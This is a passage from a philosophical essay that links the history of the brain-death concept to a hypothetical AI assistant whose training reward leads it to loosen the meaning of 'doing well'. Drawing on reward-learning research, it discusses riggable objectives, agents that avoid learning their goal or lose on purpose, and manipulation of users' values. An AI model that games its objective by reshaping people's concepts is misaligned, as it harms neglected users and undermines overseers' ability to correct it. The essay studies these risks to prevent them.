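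Some critics therefore trace the concept of brain death to the demand for organs. *Brain-Dead Patients are not Cadavers* connects the new definition of death with the goal of increasing the organ supply. *Seeking an ethical and legal way of procuring transplantable organs* grants that the idea came from intensive care, but holds that people seized on it to avoid the legal trouble of taking organs from the dying.

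These critics have some evidence. In 1966 the Belgian surgeon Guy Alexandre told a symposium that he had already used similar criteria to declare patients dead and remove their organs. Murray wrote to Beecher, "Can society afford to lose organs that are now being buried?" *Defining Death Anew* (Clinton 2025) reports that a university transplant programme requested the first American state law to recognise brain death, which Kansas passed in 1970.

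*The concept of brain death did not evolve to benefit organ transplants* (Machado, Korein and colleagues, 2007) offers a rival genealogy in which brain death came from the development of intensive care, while transplantation came separately from advances in surgery and immunosuppressive drugs. The dates support this. Schwab's case dates from the year of the first successful kidney transplant, which used a kidney from the patient's identical twin. Beecher raised the problem of "the hopelessly unconscious patient" with his dean three months before the first human heart transplant. Murray himself insisted, in the letter that asked about buried organs, that doctors had to settle when to declare death whether or not a transplant followed.

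Machado and colleagues are probably right about where the idea came from. But demand for organs may still have helped it spread, as it seems to have done in Kansas.

Their genealogy also vindicates the concept less than one might expect. Intensive care created a shortage of hospital beds, which is no better evidence of who is dead than a shortage of kidneys. Clinton points out that doctors in the 1960s had no generally accepted way to withdraw treatment from a living comatose patient. Declaring the patient dead solved that problem whether or not the patient was dead.

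Schwab's research, by contrast, could have counted against the concept. He reported on 90 patients who met his criteria. None survived, and autopsies found extensive destruction of the brain. In a later American study of 187 patients with coma, no breathing and a flat brain recording, 185 went on to cardiac arrest and the two survivors had drug intoxication. If many had recovered, doctors would have had to give up the criteria. But although these results show that such patients will not recover, they don't show that the patients are already dead. Schwab saw this difference and advised Beecher to define irreversible coma rather than death.

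### The reasons that came afterwards

According to Clinton, philosophers later tried to supply foundations for the concept of brain death, which had arisen largely from practical concerns. In 1981 an American presidential commission argued that the brain organises a living body into a whole, so without a working brain only a collection of organs remains. By the 1990s critics were pointing to brain-dead patients whose bodies still showed several kinds of organisation. A later presidential council admitted that the argument had limits and offered another, which did not convince everyone either. It argued that a living thing must work to preserve itself, that in humans this work shows in consciousness and the drive to breathe, and that a patient with total brain failure has neither.

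People who replace a failed argument with another for the same conclusion may be rationalising, or they may have recognised something they couldn't yet explain. People could tell gold from brass long before chemists could say what the difference was. Doctors may likewise have recognised a kind of death before anyone properly explained why it was death.

A more informative test would be whether the concept of death loosened whenever a looser one would have supplied more organs. In the 1970s the philosopher Robert Veatch proposed that permanent loss of consciousness should be enough for death, even if the patient could still breathe. His definition would have created many more potential donors, yet the commission rejected it. Its members doubted that doctors could apply it reliably, and they worried that such a radical change would cost the law support. Only the first worry concerns the definition's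 merits. Still, something other than the demand for organs constrained the concept of death, whereas "doing well" kept loosening because each loosening raised the score.

Nair-Collins and Miller's (2017) genealogy concerns why people still accept the concept of brain death, so Machado and colleagues' history doesn't contradict it. They argue that the conventional view of brain death is mistaken, and they attribute its persistence to its connection with transplantation. Under the "dead donor rule", surgeons may not take vital organs from a living person, so they need their donors to be dead.

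A change in the law gives this some support. Since a 1976 court case, surrogates have been able to have life-sustaining treatment stopped, so American hospitals have had less need to declare patients dead to free beds, but the need for donors has remained. *A scoping review of the perceptions of death* reports that brain death became the main route to organ donation because it increased the range and quality of the organs. Even so, Nair-Collins and Miller need their argument that the conventional view is mistaken, because their explanation of why it persists could be correct even if brain-dead patients are dead.

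The dispute over origin does affect how much weight we should give the concept's wide acceptance. According to *Death pluralism*, at least 83 countries have procedures for determining brain death. This is strong evidence for the concept if each country judged it on its merits, but weaker if many adopted it because they needed organs. The history is also a guide to where mistakes might be. In 1972 the legal scholar Alexander Capron and the bioethicist Leon Kass criticised the Kansas law for setting a precedent for judging organ donors by a different standard of death from everyone else.

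A history of the committee cannot settle whether a warm body on a ventilator is a dead person, or whether surgeons may take its heart. Answering the first question requires an account of what death is. The second may not depend on the first, since someone could reject the dead donor rule, which says that donors must be dead before surgeons remove their vital organs.

### The older concept's origin

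Returning to the heart and lungs would not escape these doubts, because social needs shaped that concept of death too. Clinton describes dying as a process with many stages, which people reduce to a single moment because society needs one. At that moment a patient becomes a corpse and other people's duties towards the person change. Heirs also need a date of death.

Before ventilators existed, a dying person's heart, lungs and brain failed at nearly the same time. People could judge death by breath and heartbeat without deciding which failure mattered, and nobody had compared that criterion with one based on the brain. When ventilators began to keep patients breathing and their hearts beating after their brains had failed, custom gave little guidance, because nobody had faced such a case before.

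There may still be a good argument for the older criterion. The philosopher Hans Jonas thought that as long as we don't know exactly where life ends, we should lean towards the possibility that the patient is alive. That argument doesn't depend on how long the criterion has existed.

In the wellbeing example, the old usage counted bearable work as part of doing well, and employers may have encouraged that because it suited them. So the critic can't assume that the old usage is better just because she has discredited the new one. If she learned that both had equally bad origins, she would have to compare them on their merits alone.

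### Evolution and the values we give to AI

The overgeneralisation objection is broadest when the origin in question is evolution, because evolution has influenced all human values. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, consider what evolutionary debunking arguments imply for alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to act on appropriate values. Many proposals would align AI with human preferences, but if natural selection shaped those preferences without regard to what is good, an AI that followed them would repeat our mistakes.

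A developer can't avoid this problem by telling the AI to follow whatever morality is true, because her judgement that this is the right instruction also comes from an evolved mind. She also can't avoid it by deciding that moral truth depends on human attitudes, because some debunking arguments still apply on that view.

Dale and Saad consider the most sweeping debunking arguments arguably the least plausible, since it may be reasonable to reject an argument that would overturn so much of what we believe. They don't conclude that developers should discard human values, but narrower arguments, such as the claim that our preference for our own species comes from tribal instincts, could still change what we ask of AI. Even these arguments can extend to other values. An AI that learned to give up speciesism for that reason might then stop treating friends and family as important, since that view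 could have a similar source.

They advise that AI should err towards changing its values too little in response to such arguments, because a bad response could make a safe AI dangerous, while even a good one would not make a dangerous AI safe. They also want human overseers to be able to correct the AI's mistakes later. They propose a "parliament" of AIs with different outlooks that acts only when its members largely agree, so that an argument that sways one of them leads to inaction rather than disaster. They haven't tested the proposal, and they accept that it is poorly suited to situations like driving, where doing nothing can be dangerous.

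This advice helps less with a concept that an AI has already changed. A rule against hasty revision protects people's current beliefs, which in the wellbeing example now reflect the assistant's usage.

Dale and Saad also warn that an AI could seek out the debunking arguments that would change its values in a direction it preferred. An AI could change people's concepts in a similar way. Suppose employers had shaped the old concept of wellbeing. The assistant could truthfully tell its users this and leave out the history of the new concept. If most concepts have embarrassing histories, whoever chooses which ones to tell can weaken whichever concept they want to replace. That is a good reason to ask about the origins of both concepts before acting on either.

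### Optimising for acceptance

The critic still needs to explain why the assistant's influence is worse than the ordinary human kind. She might say that training selects whatever people will accept, but people also choose ideas this way. In 1980 American lawyers drafted a model law, the Uniform Determination of Death Act, which recognised both the old criterion and brain death. Clinton argues that the drafters avoided saying what death is because a philosophical position would have lost them support. The strategy worked, and the act is now law in 37 states. Work to revise it began in 2020, but the committee could not agree and paused indefinitely in 2023.

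The more times someone has tried to get a concept accepted, the weaker its acceptance is as evidence that it is better than its rival. In an invented example, people accept any one presentation of a concept with probability 0.6 if the concept is better than its rival and 0.2 if it is worse. We start with even odds that it is better. The person promoting it may try several presentations, and people judge each one independently. We learn only that one succeeded.

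| Presentations tried | Chance of success if the concept is better | Chance of success if it is worse | Probability that an accepted concept is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 0.97 | 0.59 | 0.62 |
| 20 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.50 |

With n attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.4ⁿ for a better concept and 1 − 0.8ⁿ for a worse one. After twenty attempts, both chances exceed 98%, so acceptance is almost no evidence that the concept is better.

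American lawyers produced four well-known model laws on brain death between 1970 and 1980. An AI assistant in conversation with millions of people could test far more than four phrasings in an afternoon. The difference is large, but it is only in the number of attempts. By that measure, an advertising agency that tests thousands of slogans is like the assistant, and an AI that makes a single proposal to a sceptical committee is like the lawyers.

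### One source and many speakers

The assistant also speaks to the whole community, so its users' choices are correlated, as Liapis and Panagopoulos say of people who draw on the same few models. They contrast this with dispersed human innovation, but human innovation isn't always dispersed. Every child in a country can learn the same definition from a national curriculum, and the small committee at Harvard influenced medicine far beyond Boston.

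But the doctors and lawyers who took up brain death altered it. In Minnesota, doctors dropped the brain recording from the criteria. British doctors relied on the brainstem alone, so a patient with some remaining electrical activity in the cortex could be dead in Britain and alive in the United States. In an early survey of more than 400 neurologists, 15 per cent still wanted the traditional definition. These disagreements were inconvenient, but they exposed what the committee had left vague. If British and American doctors had all asked the same adviser, they might have agreed sooner and never noticed the problem.

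Srinivasan describes another obstacle people face when they try to change a concept. Their new description has to compete with the dominant one, and they often have to persuade people who stand to lose from the change. Husbands, for example, had to accept that a husband could rape his wife. Such resistance gives somebody a motive to look for objections, though it doesn't guarantee that the better concept wins, since the stronger side may wear the other down. The new usage of "wellbeing" hurts mainly lonely and ill people who have stopped speaking up, so it may meet hardly any organised resistance.

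### When the change forms the people who judge it

The most serious difference may be that the assistant shapes the people who will later decide whether its influence was good. But every culture also shapes its children in this way, and Bernard Williams thought this needn't trouble them.

Williams was replying to the philosopher Richard Rorty, who had recommended that liberals stay committed to their principles but view them with some irony, since their history might easily have led them to others. Williams saw no need for the irony. He argued that we would want a history that vindicated our outlook only if we imagined ourselves as minds without a past, choosing among all possible outlooks. But the same history formed both us and our outlook, so we can accept the outlook as ours.

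Srinivasan agrees that people must start from where they are, but she notes that they don't have to stay there, as Williams himself recognised. Inferring that they should stay would turn a fact about human limits into a defence of whatever exists. Some people may be unable to overturn their own outlook, but generations of radicals have done so, and she thinks their freedom depended on it.

Suppose a woman is born after the meaning of "doing well" has changed. She learned the phrase from her parents, who got it from the assistant, and it has never occurred to her to worry about someone who doesn't complain. The same history formed her and her outlook. If that is enough to let a liberal accept liberalism, it seems enough to let her accept the new concept. It would also be enough for any other usage that an AI established early in people's lives, so a company's influence through its assistant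 would be above criticism after a generation.

Williams's defenders can reply that he was addressing a different worry. A liberal who learns that her outlook is contingent learns only that it might have been otherwise, whereas the woman learns that an incentive would have produced her approval of the new usage even if the usage were bad. In his political writings, Williams held that people's acceptance of a justification for coercive power doesn't count if that same power produced the acceptance. The assistant coerces nobody, so his principle doesn't cover it as it stands. But the reason for the principle seems to apply, because in both cases the approval would be there whether or not it was deserved.

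This reply also allows the woman to begin with the concept she has, since she can hardly begin with any other. But she can't cite her comfort with it as a reason to keep it.

Human institutions can corrupt judgement in the same way. Srinivasan discusses the legal theorist Catharine MacKinnon, who argues that male power sets the standard of objectivity, so that seeing things objectively means seeing them as men do. MacKinnon doesn't explain how women could come to criticise such a standard, but some did, through consciousness-raising, a feminist practice in which women work out together what their situation is. If MacKinnon is even partly right, the debunking argument applies to some very old human concepts as well as to the assistant's. The critic should accept that result, since it discredits some concepts but far from all of them.

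It also suggests that the words people grow up with seldom shape their judgment completely. People can notice that those words don't fit their lives, especially when they hear others say the same. In the wellbeing example, the lonely users would be the most likely to notice, but they see few other people and may do much of their talking with the assistant.

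## What should follow when a change is discredited

Suppose the argument discredits the new usage of "wellbeing". The company's records show that the usage spread because it raised the score, nobody has found independent support for it, and people no longer trust it. They still have to decide whether to call on the night worker this week. They could return to the old concept, drop both, or keep the new one provisionally while they argue about it again.

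### Returning, suspending or keeping

The old concept was widely used before there was an assistant, and despite the discovery, that is still some evidence that it worked. If the 200 people who stopped mentioning their troubles return to it, they may get visitors again.

However, some people have come to rely on the new usage. A widower's daughter, for example, may have stopped insisting that he was too isolated to live alone once everyone began to say he was doing well. If the old usage returns, she can start insisting again with the neighbours on her side, though his life hasn't changed. A clinic that recorded patients as "doing well" in the new sense will find that many seem to have got worse overnight. People who grew up with the new usage never had the old concept, so they would have to learn it from older neighbours and take its merits largely on trust.

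If people suspend both concepts, they have to describe lives in other words. They might say that the night worker has had no visitors since spring and tells everyone he is fine. A doctor with an hour to spare could manage well this way, but people wanted a short phrase because they have little time. If neighbours visit only when they hear that someone is "doing badly", and nobody uses that phrase any more, the night worker gets no visit, just as he would under the new concept.

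Keeping the new concept provisionally spares the widower another argument and gives people time to think. But it mainly harms lonely people, who have already waited longest, and the harm grows every month as more children learn the new usage and fewer people remember the alternative. A provisional concept can easily become permanent if no one sets a date to review it.

People needn't make the same choice for every decision. Suppose an unwanted visit does 1 unit of harm and failing to visit someone who needs it does 10. If *p* is the probability that the night worker needs a visit, the expected harm is 1 − *p* from visiting him and 10*p* from staying at home. His neighbour should visit whenever *p* is above 1/11, or about 9 per cent, so she can act on the old standard without being sure it is better. Moving the widower out of his house against his wishes would do serious harm that is hard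 to undo, so his daughter should want much stronger evidence before she acts on the same standard.

Under this compromise, people will use the same phrase for two different standards, which will cause misunderstandings. It still seems better than any single response, because it protects lonely people without giving everyone else permission to run their lives.

### Legitimate and illegitimate change

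Each of these responses also changes how people think, so how it is carried out matters. In *The Value Change Problem (sequence)*, Nora Ammann starts from the premises that human values can change, that only some changes are problematic, and that AI systems are increasingly able to affect those values. She concludes that AI systems might cause illegitimate changes or prevent legitimate ones, and that both risks should be avoided. Her account is about values, but it extends fairly easily to a concept like wellbeing, which partly determines what people look after in one another.

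Ammann judges whether a change is legitimate by how it came about rather than by whether the new values are better, since a person whose values have changed will also judge the change differently. In *4. Risks from causing illegitimate value change (performative predictors)*, she suggests a criterion of self-determination, by which a change is illegitimate if something seriously impedes a person's ability to determine its course and correct it.

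Ammann illustrates this with people who come to love jazz. Daniel suspects he is missing something and goes to concerts until he enjoys them. He could stop at any time. Elsa joins a cult that uses psychological pressure and drugs to make its members love jazz. Finley watches many jazz videos because a recommender system keeps suggesting them. Ammann considers Daniel's change legitimate and Elsa's illegitimate, and thinks Finley's has features of both.

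The new usage of "wellbeing" is closest to Finley's case. Users chose to talk to the assistant and could disagree with it, but most of them didn't know that their usage was changing, so they had no chance to stop it.

Ammann's criterion and the debunking argument can give different results. She accepts that hers would rule out pressing a button that instantly made everyone peaceful, unless people could back out. Yet that change might be entirely sensitive to merit if someone had picked it because peace is good. Conversely, people can freely talk themselves into a bad concept. So we can't use her criterion to choose a concept of wellbeing, but it helps with the separate question of how to move people from one concept to another.

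Ammann's second risk, which is easier to overlook, is that an AI could prevent a legitimate change without persuading anyone. She adapts the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen's idea that people who express a value as a number begin to notice only what the number measures. A school that judges pupils by their grades may stop noticing curiosity, and then nobody can discover that the grades left it out. An AI that pursues a fixed measure very effectively would make this worse.

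A rule of always reverting discredited changes would carry the same risk. In the community that never described an unmarried woman as doing well, an assistant might wear down this prejudice because doing so raised its score. The debunking argument would apply to this change until somebody supplied independent support, and the rule would require the community to restore the prejudice before looking for that support. Some people might already have learned where the change came from, discussed it with friends who never used the assistant, and decided to keep it. The change would then be theirs in much the way Daniel's love of jazz is his, and the rule would take it away from them.

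Reversing the change could also carry the first risk. If the company quietly retrained the assistant to use "doing well" in the old sense, usage would probably drift back over a few years, and people would have as little control over the second change as they had over the first. Telling them what happened and letting them hear both usages from people who use them would be more legitimate. This is slow, and some people will keep the worse concept.

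### The assistant's goal after the discovery

A discredited change in a concept redirects the assistant just as a well-founded one would, because the assistant's objective follows the community's usage. Losing confidence in a concept doesn't change what the word means. People may go on saying "doing well" in the new sense out of habit, and as long as the panel does too, the assistant scores 700.

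*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) uses the term "performative target shift" for cases where an AI system's actions influence the preferences and values by which people later evaluate it. The shift can also affect how people repair the damage. If people returned to the old usage, the assistant would lose 200 points, so training would favour replies that discourage the return. If they dropped the phrase altogether, the panel might pick nobody, and training would favour replies that revive the phrase. If they kept the new usage provisionally, the assistant would gain from every delay in the review.

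The company could remove these incentives by writing the old definition into the objective, but the assistant would then keep using that definition after people had good reason to abandon it. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) models how a population's norms might develop when people use AI often, and warns of value lock-in, where old values become entrenched because the AI's alignment doesn't adapt. The company needs an objective that can follow changes in usage without rewarding the assistant for causing them.

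### Riggable and uninfluenceable learning

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies this problem for agents that learn their goal while pursuing it. In its example, a child will become either a banker or a doctor and asks one parent which career to aim for. The answer settles the child's goal. Banking is easier to succeed at, so a child who aims to be a banker gets a reward of 10, and one who aims to be a doctor gets 1.

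Suppose the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father will say "doctor". The child can choose the goal by choosing whom to ask, and will ask the mother. Armstrong and colleagues call such a learning process riggable, because the agent's behaviour affects which goal it should expect to end up with.

Now suppose the parents always agree, though the child doesn't know what they think. Asking either parent only reveals a fact that was already settled. This process is uninfluenceable, which means that the goal depends on the world and the agent's experience serves only as evidence about the world:

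P(goal | experience) = Σ P(goal | world) × P(world | experience)

The sum runs over all the ways the world might be. The assistant's learning process doesn't have this form, because the assistant's replies help determine what the panel will count as wellbeing.

In an intermediate case, each parent is equally likely to name either career, independently of the other. The child can't improve the odds of either answer by choosing whom to ask, so the process is unriggable, but the choice still affects the answer whenever the parents would disagree. Armstrong and colleagues use a chess example to show why this is dangerous. A coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black, and the agent is rewarded if its side wins. Before the toss, it can swap the rewards so that it is rewarded if the other side wins. The odds of being rewarded for a white win stay at one half, so the process is unriggable.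 But the agent will make the swap, because losing at chess on purpose is much easier than winning.

A riggable process can lead an agent to do things that are bad by every standard it might adopt. If the child loses 1 point by asking the mother, whichever career the child ends up with, the child still asks her, because 10 − 1 is more than 1. The same could happen with wellbeing. Suppose helpful replies would lead to 500 people doing well by the old standard and 720 by the new one, while loose replies would lead to only 480 and 700, because they take time away from helping. If the panel keeps the old standard when replies are helpful and adopts the new one when they are loose, the assistant scores 500 for helpful replies and 700 for loose ones, even though fewer people do well by either standard when replies are loose.

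Riggable agents may also avoid finding out what their goal is. Armstrong and colleagues trained simple agents on a small grid, with money on one square and a stethoscope on another. In one version, both parents would say "doctor" if asked. The agent got a higher score by its own count if it never asked, because it could then treat both careers as equally likely goals and collect the money. That score was 4.9 points, but by the correct goal it earned −0.1. An agent with an uninfluenceable goal went straight to the stethoscope and earned 0.9. A company whose assistant did best when the panel met rarely might have a similar problem.

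### Baseline usage as the goal

Armstrong and colleagues describe a way to make any such process uninfluenceable. An agent told to maximise whatever reward someone writes on a note an hour from now can write the note itself. If it is instead told to maximise the reward that someone would have written had nobody switched it on, it gains nothing by writing the note.

The corresponding rule for the assistant would define "wellbeing" by baseline usage, meaning how people would have used the word without the assistant's influence. In the earlier comparison of three towns, this rule would include the rise of 60 in the town without an assistant, but not the further 140 in the town where the assistant's objective followed current usage. The assistant could then raise its score only by improving people's lives, at least if the baseline estimate was right.

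The estimate would get worse every year. After one year, researchers could compare similar towns. After thirty, they would have to work out how people would have talked if they had grown up without the assistant, read different books and perhaps married different people. Some questions would also have no clear answer, such as whether a man whose only regular company is the assistant is doing well by baseline usage. There is nobody like him in the world without the assistant, so people there have no settled way of describing him.

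Someone must also decide what the baseline leaves out. If the baseline for each new version of the assistant leaves out only that version, the influence of earlier versions becomes part of the standard. If the baseline leaves out all AI, it will eventually describe a society that nobody remembers. And if the company hires people to estimate the baseline, the assistant can gain by influencing them.

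The other main problem with the baseline rule is that it excludes improvements that the assistant helped people find. Without the assistant, the community that was prejudiced against unmarried women might have stayed prejudiced. The rule would then have the assistant go on counting these women as doing badly after their neighbours had sincerely and rightly changed their minds. The assistant could even raise its score by encouraging the women to marry.

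The baseline rule protects the assistant's goal by making it harder for people to correct. If people could add an improvement to the goal after checking it independently, the assistant could try to influence their approval, since it would gain if they approved easier standards. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that a learning process people can modify while it is running will almost certainly be riggable. An uninfluenceable process therefore requires people to settle a great deal rigorously in advance, even what counts as asking a parent.

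### Eight objectives

Carroll and colleagues compared eight objectives, including baseline usage, that an AI might have when people's judgements can change. They considered a single person but think the same model could describe a community's changing norms.

| Objective | Whose judgement counts | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's, at each moment | The AI gains by making the person easier to please |
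| Final reward | The person's, at the end | The person's earlier objections count for nothing |
| Initial reward | The person's, at the start | It can lock in old judgements |
| Natural shifts reward | The person's, as it would have been without the AI | It gives up improvements that the AI makes possible |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person's, at each moment, but the AI must leave its natural development unchanged | The AI may be able to do very little |
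| Myopic reward | The person's, looking only one step ahead | It still allows influence that pays off at once, and limits what the AI can do |
| Privileged reward | One judgement that the designers consider correct | The designers have to know which one is correct |
| ParetoUD | Every judgement the person could come to have | Often the AI may only do nothing |

The assistant's objective is closest to real-time reward, since the panel uses whatever standard it has that month. Final reward is even more permissive. It would favour turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist in a single step, because only his opinion after the change would count.

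An AI can still have a reason to change a person when its objective is based on that person's initial judgements. Carroll and colleagues show this with an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A man named Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if poetry won't make him happy. If he becomes one, he will hate it. An AI that goes by his initial judgement will push him into poetry and keep him there, however much he comes to dislike it. The same can happen under natural shifts reward, because without the AI Derek would have kept his ambition and never acted on it.

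Carroll and colleagues propose ParetoUD to avoid harm by any standard the person could come to have. The AI may follow a policy only if the policy is at least as good as doing nothing by every such standard. Among these policies, it must choose one that can't be improved by one standard without becoming worse by another.

This works quite well for the night worker. Finding him company is an improvement by the old concept of wellbeing and, if he doesn't mind the visitors, no worse by the new one. Loosening the usage so that his neighbours leave him alone is worse by the old concept, so the assistant may not do it. But the assistant also may not argue against the prejudice about unmarried women, because people who still have the prejudice would rate the result as worse. In Bob's case and Diana's, the AI may not act at all.

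Carroll and colleagues conclude that all eight objectives either risk undesirable influence or are too cautious to be practical. They support this with simple examples in which each objective goes wrong. The examples show that no objective is safe in every situation, but not how often each would fail in practice. A company might reasonably use a cautious objective for a therapy assistant and a looser one for a chess tutor. Carroll and colleagues are cautiously optimistic, since people often help one another acceptably without a theory of whose judgement should count.

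### Can developers define manipulation?

A developer might avoid choosing among these objectives by letting the assistant's goal follow current usage, with a rule that the assistant must never manipulate anyone. Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of brain-like AI, doubts that anyone can make such a rule precise enough. In *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* (2026), he argues that what people want is partly undecided and easy to influence, so it is hard to tell whether someone's goals were changed by good advice or by manipulation.

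Byrnes thinks the ordinary distinction between counsel and manipulation depends on a mistaken picture of free will. We say that Bob manipulated Ahmed if we trace Ahmed's action back to Bob's will and stop there, and that Ahmed decided for himself if we stop at Ahmed's will. But Ahmed's will has causes too, and an AI that understood people very well would see no natural place to stop. Byrnes adds that people tend to call influence "counsel" when they like it and "manipulation" when they don't.

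He also considers several replacements for the ordinary distinction. One compares what a person wants with what they would have wanted if the AI had done nothing, which is close to the baseline rule. Byrnes objects that even telling someone a plain fact can change what they want. Max Harms, who suggested the comparison as a stopgap, answered that he meant people's ultimate values. Telling someone that a shop is closed changes their plans but not those values. Harms's answer handles cases like this one, but it helps less with wellbeing, which is close to being an ultimate value.

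Another replacement would make the AI indifferent to what people end up wanting. Byrnes thinks this would make it a poor teacher, because explaining something difficult requires caring whether the other person understands, and what people understand affects what they want.

His larger fear is that an AI with a strong goal and a rule against manipulation would gradually shift people's norms towards its goal while describing this as helpful advice. If the rule forbids whatever the community calls manipulation, the AI gains when people call fewer things manipulation, so that word would need as much protection as "wellbeing".

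Other researchers share some of this doubt. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that they disagree about how to separate harmful manipulation from legitimate influence. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) offers a working definition for testing, which is influencing people's decisions by deliberately circumventing or weakening their capacity to reason. But the assistant could loosen how a word is used without intending to, through habits it picked up in training, and could give people a respectable argument for the change.

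Byrnes's doubt is a bigger problem for Ammann's criterion than for the debunking argument. Her criterion requires an account of when a change is self-determined, and he questions whether that idea can be made precise. A critic who uses the debunking argument can show that the incentive was insensitive to merit without deciding whether anyone was manipulated.

One reply in the discussion of Byrnes's post defends a concept like manipulation by arguing that a general intelligence has to divide problems among its parts, and would achieve little if the part working on one goal kept taking over the others. So there may be a natural form of non-manipulation for researchers to discover. Byrnes answers that human minds don't consist of such separate parts, and that people keep their larger aims in the background while they work on smaller ones. Even if the reply is right about minds, it may not help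 people who are still working out what they want.

The best reply to Byrnes is that people can judge for themselves what is manipulative, even though there is no sharp line, as another commenter on his post suggests. They can tell an AI not to influence them in any way they would consider manipulative, and to ask them about borderline cases. The assistant might then have to tell its users that it had begun to call people without complaints "doing well", that this raised its score, and that they could tell it to stop. This would give users some of the control that Ammann's criterion requires, without a definition that settles every case.

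Other commenters point out an obvious weakness in the reply. An AI that can influence what people want can also influence which questions they ask and what they regard as manipulation. Advance consent isn't a full answer either, since some people who agree to therapy later feel that the therapist manipulated them.

These objections are weaker if people make the judgement early and the AI can't affect who makes it. In its first year, the company could ask a panel whether the assistant should describe someone as doing well when all it knows is that he hasn't complained. The company could record the answer and have people who don't use the assistant check its replies against that record. The panel could revise its answer later, but only after hearing from those people. This would catch the change in "doing well" if someone thought to ask about the phrase before its usage began to shift.
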